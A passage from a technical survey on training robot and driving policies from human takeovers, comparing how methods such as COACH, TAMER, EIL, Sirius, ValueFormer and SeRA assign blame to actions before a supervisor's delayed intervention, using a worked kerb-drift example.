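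Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters. The fraction is the change in $\theta$ that would make the action taken $d$ steps ago more likely. The eligibility trace $e$ is a running sum of these changes that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at every step. When the trainer gives a signal $f$, the algorithm moves $\theta$ along the trace, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. The action $d$ steps back therefore gets the most blame from a penalty, and an action $k$ steps older gets $\lambda^k$ times as much.

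MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set $d$ to 6 steps, about 0.2 seconds, and $\lambda$ to 0.95 for ordinary signals, so an action's share halved every 0.45 seconds. For a strong reward they set $\lambda$ to 0.9999, so the share took nearly four minutes to halve and one reward could reinforce a whole sequence of movements.

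With the same 0.2-second delay in the kerb case, $d$ is 2 and the trace starts at step 117. The steering error is 17 steps older, so its weight is $0.95^{17}$, or 0.42, and each of the three braking steps in the trace gets more than twice as much. Setting $d$ to 19 would start the trace at the steering error and leave out all later steps. But if the agent wrenched the wheel and the human took over at step 106, the trace would start at step 86, before the wrench, which would get no blame.

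*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to deep neural networks, shows how much the right value of $d$ can vary. It reports that a delay of one step, just over a second, worked for its trainer and task, and it describes $d$ as specific to both.

The TurtleBot learned all five of its behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. TAMER, using a uniform delay density from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that built on earlier lessons. A co-author was the only trainer. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute TAMER's failures mainly to how it interprets feedback, regardless of when it arrives. TAMER treats each score as the value to predict, so mild approval after several strong approvals lowers the prediction for a good action.

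In another of their experiments, people recruited online all watched a virtual dog take the same moderately good route to a goal and scored it from −50 to 50. Those who had just watched it behave badly gave its first step an average of +9.8, while those who had already seen it take this route gave an average of −18.3. If supervisors also judge a car against its recent driving, they may take over after a steering error in one month but not after the same error in another. A learner that pools data from the two months would then be learning from two different standards.

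### Feedback with a random delay

Researchers can measure the effect of ignoring the delay only if they know the true delay. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) therefore used a program as the trainer. In an 8×8 maze, the program approved moves that brought the agent closer to the goal and disapproved the others. Its feedback came immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. A learner that treats this feedback as immediate assigns 70 per cent of it to the wrong move.

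They tried this with a DQN, a neural network that learns a value function from the task's rewards. Adding the feedback to those rewards helped when there was no delay, but with the random delay the agent did about as well as a DQN without feedback. Arakawa and colleagues also write that feedback treated as immediate could have totally "negative" effects on learning. Their discussion of the maze results supports the weaker claim that the delay removed the benefit, and they present the scores only as curves.

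DQN-TAMER separately learns a value function from the task's rewards and a model of the trainer in the style of Deep TAMER. The agent chooses actions using a weighted sum of the two, and the weight on the trainer model shrinks during training. The trainer model used a delay distribution in which zero, one and two steps were equally likely. This distribution was wrong, but DQN-TAMER still outperformed the other methods in the maze and in a taxi-driving game.

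This was a mild error, however. The assumed delays covered the same three steps as the true ones and averaged 1 step instead of 0.8. Arakawa and colleagues did not run the method with the correct probabilities, so it is unknown how much the error hurt performance. A density that stops at 0.8 seconds when the lag is 2 seconds is a more serious error, because the action at fault gets no credit. DQN-TAMER could also learn from its value function. Deep TAMER, which had only the feedback, did especially badly when feedback was rare, and takeovers are rarer than key presses.

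### Averaging over many takeovers

Knox and Stone designed TAMER for a trainer who sees an action and judges it at once. They did not address tasks where behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results are delayed, leaving these for later work. Late takeovers belong with those tasks. With one takeover, the long uniform density cannot distinguish step 100 from the 37 other steps it covers, but with many takeovers it sometimes can, because the agent only has to compare actions available in the same state.

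Suppose a log contains 100 drifts like the one in the kerb case, all with the same lag, and the learner labels each step with the sum of its credited signals, or zero if it has none. In the middle of the lane, the policy went straight 100,000 times, and 2,000 of those steps fell within range of a takeover. The average labels are as follows.

| Where the car is | Action | If the policy always brakes at step 115 | If it brakes in 50 drifts and coasts in 50 |
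|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | Go straight | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| Middle of the lane | Steer toward the kerb | −0.026 | −0.026 |
| Close to the kerb | Brake | −0.026 | −0.026 |
| Close to the kerb | Coast | no data | −0.026 |

In the middle of the lane, going straight now looks about 50 times better than steering toward the kerb, so the learner has found the action at fault. For every takeover, the good driving before the error got more than half the blame, but uneventful driving outweighs that blame.

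Close to the kerb, the result depends on what else the policy tried. If it sometimes coasted, the supervisor took over then too, so the log gives no reason to abandon braking. If it always braked, the model has no examples of coasting, and its prediction for coasting may still be near the starting value of zero. A greedy agent would then coast toward the kerb. This mistake may stay hidden until a gust of wind or a parked van forces the car close to the kerb, because a car that no longer steers toward the kerb rarely gets there otherwise. Braking near the kerb in drives that end well, such as ordinary parking, would also keep the model from blaming braking, if it treats those states as similar.

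Blaming harmless steps can also help by accident. Penalizing the policy for holding the wheel straight while the car drifts makes it try other actions, and steering back at any point until step 112 would have prevented the takeover.

Some theory supports the averaging. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed E-COACH, a version of COACH with no delay term and a trace that does not fade, so each signal affects all earlier actions in the episode equally. They proved that when the signals are the task's own rewards, E-COACH's average update is the same as that of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Crediting all earlier actions equally therefore need not mislead the learner in the long run.

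The kerb case shows why. Suppose the policy brakes with probability 0.9 near the kerb and coasts otherwise, and the supervisor takes over in either case. In a simple policy with one adjustable preference for each action, a penalty on braking lowers the preference for braking by an amount proportional to 0.1, the probability of not braking. A penalty on coasting raises the preference for braking by an amount proportional to 0.9. Braking happens nine times as often, so the two effects cancel on average. This requires the log to contain some coasting, which a supervisor has good reason to prevent near a kerb.

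The credit formula contains no term for the state or the action. If the steering at step 100 and the straight driving at step 90 were swapped, each step would still get 2.6 per cent of the credit. Only data from other drives can separate good actions from bad ones, and this requires a policy that varies its behaviour and a supervisor whose standards stay about the same. More drives don't help if the density gives no credit to the action at fault. With the uniform density from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the braking would receive blame in all 100 drifts and the steering in none.

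### Later use

Researchers still used TAMER to study human teachers after 2018. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum use it to train an agent in the video game Infinite Mario. They filmed the trainers' faces to test whether expressions could replace feedback given by pressing keys, because people press the keys often at first but seldom later.

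Among newer systems built for takeovers, RLIF uses no delay density, and the fixed delay $k^*$ of Bi and colleagues amounts to a density with all its weight on one value. A pre-takeover window gives much the same result as a uniform density over a short range, and it needs no estimate of how people's delays vary.

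## Labelling a window of steps before the takeover

A pre-takeover window gives the same label to every step within a chosen distance before the takeover. Some methods train the learner to avoid the actions in the window, while others exclude them from training. A window length that hurts learning with one kind of label can be almost harmless with the other.

### Marking the steps as bad

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). HG-DAgger keeps only the steps on which the supervisor was driving, but EIL also uses those on which the agent was driving. It assumes that the supervisor considers some state-action pairs good enough, leaves the agent alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as the agent leaves them.

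The learner fits a function $Q(s,a)$ that gives worse actions higher scores, and the policy takes the action with the lowest score. Each logged step imposes a condition on the scores, two of them relative to a fixed threshold $B$:

| Logged steps | Condition |
|---|---|
| Agent driving, no takeover soon afterwards | $Q(s,a)\le B$ |
| Agent driving, just before a takeover | $Q(s,a)>B$ |
| Supervisor driving | $Q(s,a)<Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ |

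Training penalizes each score by the amount it violates its condition, so a good step with a score above $B$ gets a penalty of $Q(s,a)-B$. If every action scores exactly $B$, these penalties are all zero, so something else, such as a margin or the starting values, has to keep the scores apart.

The condition on the supervisor's steps only ranks the actions available in a given state. Steering away from a kerb may be the best action for a car that is already close to it, even though the car should not have been there. A designer can therefore also mark the supervisor's first few steps as bad.

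Spencer and colleagues give a small example in which HG-DAgger can fail. From the starting state, going left leads to a state where the supervisor always takes over, and going right avoids it. HG-DAgger has data only from the state after the left turn, so it can learn to copy the supervisor perfectly there and still go left every time. EIL marks the left turn as bad and learns to go right. The left turn is the last action before the takeover, so a one-step window is enough to catch it, but in the kerb case 19 other steps separate the action at fault from the takeover.

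They also tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car, with a human supervisor who tried to intervene as consistently as possible. HG-DAgger learned to take a sharp corner without collisions after 223 steps of human driving, and EIL after 311. Behaviour cloning still collided after 1,680. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved. Its steering was almost twice as jerky as the human's, while EIL's was about a fifth jerkier than the human's. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to HG-DAgger's training data, which consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries. In simulation, with a program as the supervisor, EIL needed less data than all the other methods.

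Spencer and colleagues used a 15-step window in these tests because the car's planner chose paths 15 steps long. At every step, the planner chose one of 64 such paths, each about three metres long, and the car drove the first step of it before the planner chose again. A car that reached a bad state had typically been choosing paths into it for about 15 steps, so it was reasonable to mark those choices as bad. The supervisor's reaction time mattered less because it was usually much shorter. This argument doesn't apply to a policy that chooses one steering angle at a time, because its action at step 105 does not include a path that ends at the kerb.

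### What a bad label does in the kerb case

With a five-step window, EIL labels the braking as bad but the steering error at step 100 as good enough, because it gives that label to every agent step outside the window. A 15-step window begins at step 105 and has the same effect. A 30-step window begins at step 90, so EIL labels the steering error as bad, along with 29 steps that did not cause the takeover.

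Labels from many drives can partly correct each other, as the credits did. In the same log of 100 drifts and 100,000 steps of going straight in mid-lane, the labels add up as follows.

| Window | Going straight in mid-lane | Steering toward the kerb | Holding the wheel straight while drifting | Braking near the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 100,000 good | 100 good | 1,400 good | 500 bad |
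| 15 steps | 100,000 good | 100 good | 400 good, 1,000 bad | 500 bad |
| 30 steps | 99,000 good, 1,000 bad | 100 bad | 1,400 bad | 500 bad |

If the learner scored each kind of step separately and broke as few conditions as possible, each score would fall on the side of $B$ where most of its labels lie. With the 30-step window, the learner would then score the steering correctly, because the correct labels on going straight from uneventful driving outnumber the 1,000 wrong ones. With the 15-step window, it would score the steering error as acceptable but discourage holding the wheel straight late in the drift. A car trained this way might still steer toward the kerb and then learn to steer back before the last chance at step 112.

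All three windows label braking near the kerb as bad, but the supervisor's own driving can partly correct this. If the supervisor brakes at step 120, the third condition ranks braking above every other action in a state almost identical to the one at step 119. If the supervisor only turns the wheel, the policy learns to turn the wheel, and nothing in the log favours braking.

The 30-step window looks good here only because takeovers are rare. A half-trained policy might need a takeover after every 40 steps of its own driving. Three quarters of its steps would then fall inside the window, and going straight would get more bad labels than good ones. Zhu and colleagues report that their version of EIL performed poorly in simulated driving when they marked all 30 steps before each takeover as bad.

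EIL's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover errors of this kind. After $N$ rounds of driving and retraining, at least one of the resulting policies has an expected penalty of at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on the states it visits. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average penalty of the best single set of parameters in hindsight, and $\gamma_N$ shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows, provided the penalties are convex in the parameters. A version of the guarantee holds even if the supervisor only presses an emergency stop. But the penalty measures disagreement with the labels, and a function that rates the steering at step 100 as good and the braking as bad fits the five-step labels perfectly.

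Inconsistent supervisors also limit what EIL can learn. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network as the supervisor in a simulated racing game. The network often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so some good states and some bad ones got the wrong label. EIL and HG-DAgger learned fastest at first, but both then stopped improving. Human supervisors are probably inconsistent too, given how much the same driver's delay varied in the study by Mole and colleagues.

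### Giving the steps no weight

A designer who doubts that every step in the window is bad can leave the whole window out of training instead of labelling it. This idea grew out of intervention-weighted regression, a form of behaviour cloning from *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020). People in that study tended to take over when a robot had trouble entering a "bottleneck", a difficult part of the task, and to hand back control once it was through. The method therefore gives the supervisor's corrections extra weight in training. It treats all other steps alike, so the learner also copies the mistakes that led to the takeovers.

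Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, separated out those mistakes. Their system, Sirius, sorts logged steps into full human demonstrations, human interventions, ordinary robot steps and the robot steps just before an intervention. It then trains the policy by weighted behaviour cloning, in which each example counts in proportion to a weight. If a class $c$ makes up a share $P(c)$ of the data and the designer wants it to count as a share $P^*(c)$, the weight of each of its steps is

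$$w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

Liu and colleagues set the share of interventions to one half and that of pre-intervention steps to zero. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot steps make up the rest. The following numbers are illustrative:

| Class of step | Share of the log | Share in training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Human interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
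| Robot, just before an intervention | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Robot, all other steps | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

The kerb policy steered toward the kerb on 100 of 100,100 mid-lane steps, and a policy cloned from that log without a window would do so equally often. A window of 20 or 30 steps removes all 100 errors from the data, so the new policy goes straight. The 30-step window also removes 1,000 good examples of going straight, but this hardly matters because 99,000 remain. A five-step window removes only the braking and leaves the errors in the data.

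Dropping the braking steps does less damage than labelling them as bad, because it does not train the policy to avoid braking. But the policy loses its examples of braking near the kerb, and has to learn what to do there from the supervisor's actions at step 120 and later.

A zero weight never discourages an action. Suppose the policy steers toward kerbs because it has copied demonstrations of parking. Deleting the 100 bad examples leaves those demonstrations in place, so the policy may keep steering toward kerbs. Labelling step 100 as bad would at least discourage this.

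Liu and colleagues tested Sirius with a robot arm on two simulated and two real tasks, such as fitting gears onto shafts. After three rounds of supervised work and retraining, the arm working alone succeeded more often on all four tasks with Sirius than with intervention-weighted regression. They report that Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on real hardware. For each real task, they trained each method once, chose the best of five saved versions in a few short trials and then ran it 32 times, so the 27 per cent figure rests on little data.

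That comparison also mixes two changes, because intervention-weighted regression both reduces the weight of the demonstrations and keeps the steps before takeovers. Liu and colleagues tested the window separately on the two simulated tasks, using only data from the first round. Sirius did worse than its standard version when trained with the pre-intervention steps counted as ordinary robot steps. An offline reinforcement-learning method that received a small negative reward for each of those steps also did worse than standard Sirius on the same data.

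Liu and colleagues based the window's length on their operator's observed reaction time to unwanted behaviour, which averaged two seconds. The robot took about 15 actions in that time, so the window covered 15 steps. In the kerb case, where the car takes 10 steps per second, a two-second window covers steps 100 to 119 and just catches the steering error. Copying the 15 steps instead of the two seconds would start the window at step 105 and miss the error. Only one person supervised each task, and Liu and colleagues caution that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk.

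### Leaving part of the run-up unlabelled

A designer may be fairly sure that the robot was in trouble one second before the takeover but much less sure about four seconds before it. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) builds this uncertainty into its labels. The paper comes from Chef Robotics, whose two-armed robot assembles sandwiches from six ingredients. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy doesn't measure its own progress, so an operator can't tell from its output whether a sandwich is going wrong.

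ValueFormer is a small second network that monitors the robot. Twice a second, it takes the last eight seconds of camera images and arm positions and outputs two numbers, a smooth estimate of progress through the task and a sharp signal that separates normal running from a mistake. To train the sharp signal, Sa and colleagues marked the beginning and end of mistakes by hand and added labels taken automatically from the log of operator takeovers.

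To allow for the operator's delay, they started the mistake label before the takeover:

| Time relative to the takeover | Label for the sharp signal | Steps in the kerb case |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 s before | Normal | Up to 69 |
| 5 s to 1.5 s before | None: left out of training | 70–104 |
| 1.5 s before to 3 s after | Mistake | 105–149 |

The steering error at step 100 falls in the unlabelled stretch, so the rule labels it neither good nor bad. EIL with a 15-step window also starts its bad labels at step 105, but it would have labelled step 100 good enough. Leaving the stretch unlabelled discards 30 ordinary steps before the error, 70 to 99, and four more after it. This loss matters little if the log contains plenty of normal driving.

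The mistake label on steps 115 to 119 is also less harmful here than in EIL. ValueFormer's sharp signal describes the situation, and a car about to reach the kerb is in trouble whether or not it brakes. The label counts against the braking only if an engineer later uses the signal to choose which actions the policy should copy.

The smooth estimate uses the same times but has no gap. Its target rises toward 1 during a successful episode and is multiplied by a factor around each takeover. The factor falls steadily from 1 to 0.2 between 5 and 1.5 seconds before the operator steps in, stays at 0.2 until halfway through the takeover, and returns to 1 when the operator hands back control. At step 100 the factor would be about 0.31.

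Sa and colleagues argue for gradual targets partly because labels can reach too far back. A common method assigns 0 to every frame of a failed episode, in effect treating the whole episode as the bad window. Early frames look the same in failed and successful episodes, so the network learns to predict failure when nothing has gone wrong. For failed episodes, they instead let the target follow the success curve up to the stage at which a person judged that things had gone wrong, and then decay. The network fitted these targets with about a quarter of the error of four alternatives. However, each version was scored against its own targets, so the result shows that the labels are easier to learn, but not that they are more accurate.

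### How well the takeover labels worked

To test the labels taken from takeovers, Sa and colleagues recorded 134 rollouts (attempts at the task) with 333 takeovers, and set aside 24 of the rollouts for testing. They trained one detector on the hand-marked mistakes alone and another on both those mistakes and the takeovers. For the alert figures below, both detectors had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent of frames.

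| Measure on the 24 test rollouts | Hand-marked mistakes only | With takeover labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Mistakes flagged before the operator reacted | 35% | 95% |
| Median lead over the operator | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

Average precision summarizes the share of flagged frames that were real mistakes across all possible alarm thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1. Sa and colleagues trained 48 versions with takeover labels and six without. The worst of the 48 beat the best of the six, so the improvement did not depend on one favorable setting.

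The test labels also come from takeovers, as Sa and colleagues point out. The average precision therefore measures how well the detector predicts where the operator stepped in, which may not be where the robot failed. A detector that had learned this operator's habits would score well, even on unnecessary takeovers. The detector with takeover labels was also trained on recordings from the same set as the test rollouts, which may explain some of its advantage.

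The lead time is measured back from the logged moment of the takeover, so the problem with the test labels does not affect it. The detector usually raised the alarm before the operator acted, but the lead time does not show whether the alarm came soon after the mistake. Sa and colleagues report that the network's predictions trail the true failure by several seconds, about half the length of its eight-second history. If the same holds for takeovers, a mistake typically began about four seconds before the alarm and six seconds before the operator stepped in. The action at fault would then often come before the unlabelled stretch, among the steps where the sharp signal's target is still "normal".

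### From a detector to training weights

Sa and colleagues then used ValueFormer to choose what the sandwich policy should copy. All three of their training schemes gave the operator's frames a weight of 9. They differed in how they weighted the robot's own frames in episodes with a takeover:

- The control, a version of intervention-weighted regression, gave all of them a weight of 1.
- The mask gave a weight of 0 to frames that the sharp signal classed as a mistake, and 1 to the rest.
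- The progress weighting compared the smooth estimate at each frame with the estimate 50 frames later. A frame with a change of $A$ got the weight $e^{A/0.3}$, with limits at 0.1 and 9.

The mask works much like Sirius, except that a network chooses the frames to drop, so the length of the dropped stretch can differ from one takeover to the next. The progress weighting depends on later frames, so it acts very differently on a late takeover. Suppose a similar network monitors the car, and at step 110 its sharp signal switches to "mistake" and its smooth estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Fifty frames last about 1.7 seconds at the sandwich robot's 30 control steps per second, which is about 17 of the car's steps.

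The mask would drop steps 110 to 119, including all the braking, and the policy would keep copying the steering error at full weight. The progress weighting would cut the weight of steps 93 to 109 to 0.19, because the estimate is 0.5 lower 17 steps after each of them. Those steps are the steering error and 16 harmless steps. The braking would keep a weight of about 1 or more, because by then the estimate has already fallen.

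On the real robot, each policy made 20 sandwiches, two in a row without a reset. Sa and colleagues also tested the original policy, which had not trained on any takeovers.

| | No takeover data | Control | Mask | Progress weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches completed | 13 of 20 (65%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Second sandwich of each pair completed | 50% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
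| Ingredients missed or damaged | 10 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Picked an ingredient already placed | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The gain from 70 to 85 per cent amounts to three more sandwiches, and Sa and colleagues describe it as within noise (a standard test gives $p=0.45$). They ran the four policies in separate sessions, so differences in ingredient layout may have affected the scores. Several other improvements in the table come from the same three sandwiches. All the results are from one task on one station.

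The repeated picks are harder to explain as a side effect of those three sandwiches, though four events are still few. The original policy never made this error in its 20 attempts, but the control did, so training on takeovers without removing the steps that led to them may have taught the robot the error. More correction data did not remove the error in the control. Sa and colleagues think the two weightings removed it by reducing the influence of the drift that precedes a repeated pick, while keeping the operator's corrections at full weight.

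### How long the window should be

A longer window catches the action at fault more often and mislabels more harmless steps. Let $L$ be the lag in steps and $w$ the length of the window. If a missed fault does harm $m$ and each mislabelled harmless step does harm $h$, the expected harm per takeover is

$$m\,P(L>w)+h\,\big[w-P(L\le w)\big]$$

If the lag were always 20 steps, a shorter window would mislabel steps and still miss the fault. A 20-step window would include the fault but mislabel the other 19 steps, so it would be worth using only if missing the fault did more harm than 19 wrong labels.

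Real lags vary, which favours a window longer than the average lag. If lags follow the bell curve used earlier, with an average of 20 steps and a standard deviation of 3, a 20-step window includes the fault in about 57 per cent of takeovers and a 25-step window in about 97 per cent. If missing the fault is 50 times as harmful as one wrong label, 25 steps is the best length. If it is less than about 25 times as harmful, it is best to use no window. Liu and colleagues set their window to the operator's average reaction time, so it probably missed the start of the trouble in many of the slower takeovers.

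Marking a good step as bad does more harm than dropping it from the log, especially when the log has few other examples of the same action in similar states. Dropping one good step from a large log does almost no harm, so methods that drop steps can use long windows when takeovers are rare.

None of the three groups derived its window from a measured lag between the action at fault and the takeover:

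| Method | Window | Basis for the length | Step 100 in the kerb case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL (Spencer and colleagues) | Last 15 steps marked bad | Length of the planner's paths | Approved |
| Sirius (Liu and colleagues) | Last 2 s (15 steps) given no weight | One operator's average reaction time | Dropped at 2 s, copied at 15 steps |
| ValueFormer (Sa and colleagues) | Last 1.5 s marked as a mistake, the 3.5 s before that unlabelled | A fixed allowance for the operator's delay | Unlabelled |

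Spencer and colleagues write that a badly chosen window gradually reduces EIL's performance to that of HG-DAgger, but their small-car tests used only a 15-step window. Sa and colleagues tried longer times, starting the mistake label 2 seconds before the takeover and the run-up label 6 seconds before it, and takeover labels still improved detection. Those tests measured agreement with takeovers, so they can't show which window best captures the robot's actual errors.

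Any fixed length also fits some errors better than others. If the agent jerks the wheel sharply at step 100 and this brings the takeover earlier, to step 106, a 25-step window covers steps 81 to 105 and includes 19 steps of good driving from before the error. A five-step window covers steps 101 to 105 and misses the error by one step.

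## Supplying the right action for the steps before the takeover

A label that marks steering toward the kerb at step 100 as bad does not specify what the policy should do instead. The supervisor's first correction does not either, because it suits a car that is already beside the kerb. Some methods work out a better action for the earlier steps afterwards, and others help the supervisor step in sooner.

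### Interpolating back from the takeover

Backtracking, the technique from Bi and colleagues, replaces the actions before a takeover with a smooth transition from an earlier good action to the supervisor's correction. The supervisor reacts after an unknown delay $k^*$, so the designer has to choose a number $M$ large enough that the action $M$ steps before the takeover was still good. While the policy drives, the algorithm keeps the last $M$ states and actions in a queue. When the supervisor takes over at step $t$ with action $a^*_t$, the algorithm keeps the queued states but replaces each queued action with a blend of $a^*_t$ and $a_{t-M}$. It adds the rewritten steps to the training set alongside the supervisor's own driving, and behaviour cloning treats both as expert examples.

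The paper gives no formula for the blend. With a straight line, the action $j$ steps before the takeover becomes

$$a'_{t-j}=\left(1-\frac{j}{M}\right)a^*_t+\frac{j}{M}\,a_{t-M}$$

Suppose that the policy turned the wheel 5 degrees toward the kerb at step 100 and held it straight from then on, and that the supervisor turns it 20 degrees the other way at step 120. The rewritten steering then depends on $M$:

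| $M$ | Step assumed good | New steering at step 100 | New steering at step 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | Not in the queue | Straight |
| 20 | 100 | 5° toward the kerb | 7.5° away |
| 21 | 99 | 1° away | 10.5° away |
| 30 | 90 | 6.7° away | 13.3° away |

With $M=10$, the step assumed good comes one second after the drift began. The wheel was straight at that step, so the policy learns to steer straight when the car is heading for the kerb. The first correction, of 2 degrees, comes at step 111. Backtracking discards most of the policy's other driving, so the new data contain neither the steering error nor the correct action to replace it.

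Setting $M$ to 20 matches the lag exactly, but the algorithm then assumes the action at fault is good and adds it to the training set as an example to copy. Setting $M$ to 21 fixes this by moving the start of the line to step 99. With a much longer queue of $M=30$, the policy learns to steer up to 6 degrees away from the kerb at steps 91 to 99, when the car was in the middle of its lane, and the training set contains less uneventful driving to outweigh this.

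If the supervisor steers without braking, neither endpoint of the blend includes any braking, so the blend also removes it from steps 115 to 119. In the experiments by Bi and colleagues, the brake was either on or off, and they do not explain how they interpolated it.

They also do not report $M$. For a policy without sub-goals, their logs averaged 23 frames per intervention with Backtracking and 17 when they used only the intervention. That difference would fit an $M$ of about six, or 1.5 seconds at their four frames per second, but for the policy with sub-goals the difference was only two frames.

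### Aiming beyond the takeover

Their other method splits the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts a sub-goal, a list of numbers that summarizes the state the car should be in $k$ steps from now. The lower level picks the steering and braking that lead there. Nobody has to label the sub-goals, because the state the car actually reached $k$ steps later is the training target. Training pulls the predicted sub-goal toward that state and pushes it away from a randomly chosen one. Without the push, the network could cut its error to zero by giving the same output for every image.

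A late takeover changes the actions around it more than it changes where the car ends up. Supervisors who step in at step 110 and step 120 steer differently, but both have the car back in the middle of the lane a few seconds later. If $k$ is large enough, both drives give the learner the same sub-goal. If $k$ is too large, the lower level struggles to choose the current action from such a distant sub-goal. Bi and colleagues tried $k$ = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 frames, and 5 frames (1.25 seconds) worked best.

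A sub-goal 1.25 seconds ahead would be too near for the kerb case, because it shows the car still on its way to the kerb, and the upper level learns to aim for that. If the car is back in the middle of its lane at step 140, the sub-goal for step 100 has to lie four seconds ahead to skip the drift. The longest setting tested was 3.75 seconds, which is also too short.

Using both methods together also mismatches actions and states. Backtracking changes the actions before the takeover but not the states that followed them, so the lower level may learn to steer away from the kerb in order to reach it.

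The combination still gave the best results in the CARLA driving simulator. Each policy first copied 30 minutes of recorded driving. In every later round it drove for 15 minutes among 80 other vehicles while an expert, part steering program and part human, stood ready to intervene. Bi and colleagues measured how long and how far the car went between interventions, and each method improved both on its own. They report these results only as curves, so the size of the gains is hard to state. They also neither set nor measured the expert's delay, so it is unclear how either method would perform with a longer one.

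In the physical test, Bi and colleagues ran Backtracking without sub-goals on a one-tenth-scale truck that drove among pedestrians. The truck needed less new data as training went on, a sign that people intervened less, but Bi and colleagues did not run another method on it for comparison.

### Relabelling old driving with a newer policy

Interpolation uses only two actions and the time between them. A policy that has since trained on more takeovers may choose better actions in the old states, and *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) uses such a policy to relabel those states. Its method, SeRA, is for robot arms whose policy predicts 16 actions at a time. SeRA needs the human corrections, the recordings of the robot acting alone, and a saved copy of the policy from each training round.

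SeRA runs the saved copies on observations from earlier rounds and takes the newest copy's actions as candidate labels. It accepts a candidate only if at least ten copies trained after the recording are available and their predictions nearly agree. If they disagree on one action in the 16-action sequence, SeRA rejects that action and all later ones.

Copies of the same policy can agree and still be wrong. SeRA therefore trains the policy toward a range of actions around the candidate $\tilde a$. The range reaches as far as the action $a^r$ that the robot actually took:

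$$\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert\le\lVert a^r-\tilde a\rVert$$

The method assumes that this range contains an optimal action, which is easier to satisfy than the assumption that $\tilde a$ itself is optimal.

Suppose the original policy steered 5 degrees toward the kerb at step 100 and later copies go straight. The range then runs from 5 degrees toward the kerb to 5 degrees away from it. This is a weak correction because the original error is still on the edge of the range, and SeRA relies on many such ranges to narrow the choice. SeRA handles the braking better, because if later copies brake near the kerb as the original did, the radius is zero and the policy keeps copying the braking.

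The same rule does harm when the error survives retraining. Later copies trained on corrections from step 120 onward may still steer toward the kerb when the car is in the middle of the lane. Their actions then match each other and the recorded action, so SeRA trains the learner to copy the error.

Li and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, and removed its parts one at a time in a version where every method trained on the same recordings. These are the success rates on two of the tasks:

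| Version | Square | ThreePiece |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| Human corrections only, no relabelling | 93.3% | 97.1% |
| Nearly exact labels instead of ranges | 59.4% | 36.3% |
| No agreement test | 31.4% | 9.5% |

On these tasks, relabelling raises success by two or three points with both safeguards in place, but can lower it by more than 80 without them. Copying the robot's recorded actions also hurt performance. When the researchers added intervention-weighted regression or Sirius to their base method, which learns only from human corrections, success fell on four of the five tasks in this setting and on all five when each method collected its own data.

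The simulated teacher stepped in as soon as the robot's action differed too much from its own. It checked less often as training went on, but the experiments contain no systematic delay like the one in the kerb case. A human supervised the one physical task, in which the robot had to pick two tomatoes and put them in a bowl. SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, the version without relabelling in 12, and the base method in 8.

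People can also supply the better action in words. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), the user stops the robot and explains the mistake, for example "You should aim at the nut to grasp it." A language model is given this sentence, the positions of the robot and the nut, and a list of eight possible movements, and picks new actions for the steps before the stop. In the kerb case, a supervisor might say "stay in the middle of the lane", and a model could work out that the action at step 100 should have been to drive straight. Somebody still has to decide how many steps to relabel. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) uses spoken corrections to retrain the part of a robot's policy that chooses its next instruction, and also saves the two seconds before each correction to allow for human reaction time.

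### Showing the supervisor a forecast

An alarm can prompt an earlier takeover, as the detector on the sandwich robot might, but a supervisor can also watch a prediction of the agent's path. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a display, updated once a second, that shows where the agent will be over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action. The human takes over if the predicted path ends in a crash or leaves the road.

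The method, PPL, then extends the correction forward. Suppose the human chooses $a_h$ where the agent would have chosen $a_n$. PPL assumes that the human would prefer $a_h$ to $a_n$ in the current state and in each of the next $L$ predicted states $\tilde s$, and trains the policy $\pi$ to reduce

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss shrinks as the policy becomes more likely to choose the human's action than its own. PPL adds ordinary behaviour cloning on the human's steps.

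Cai and colleagues prove that the gap in performance between the human and the agent is at most of the order of

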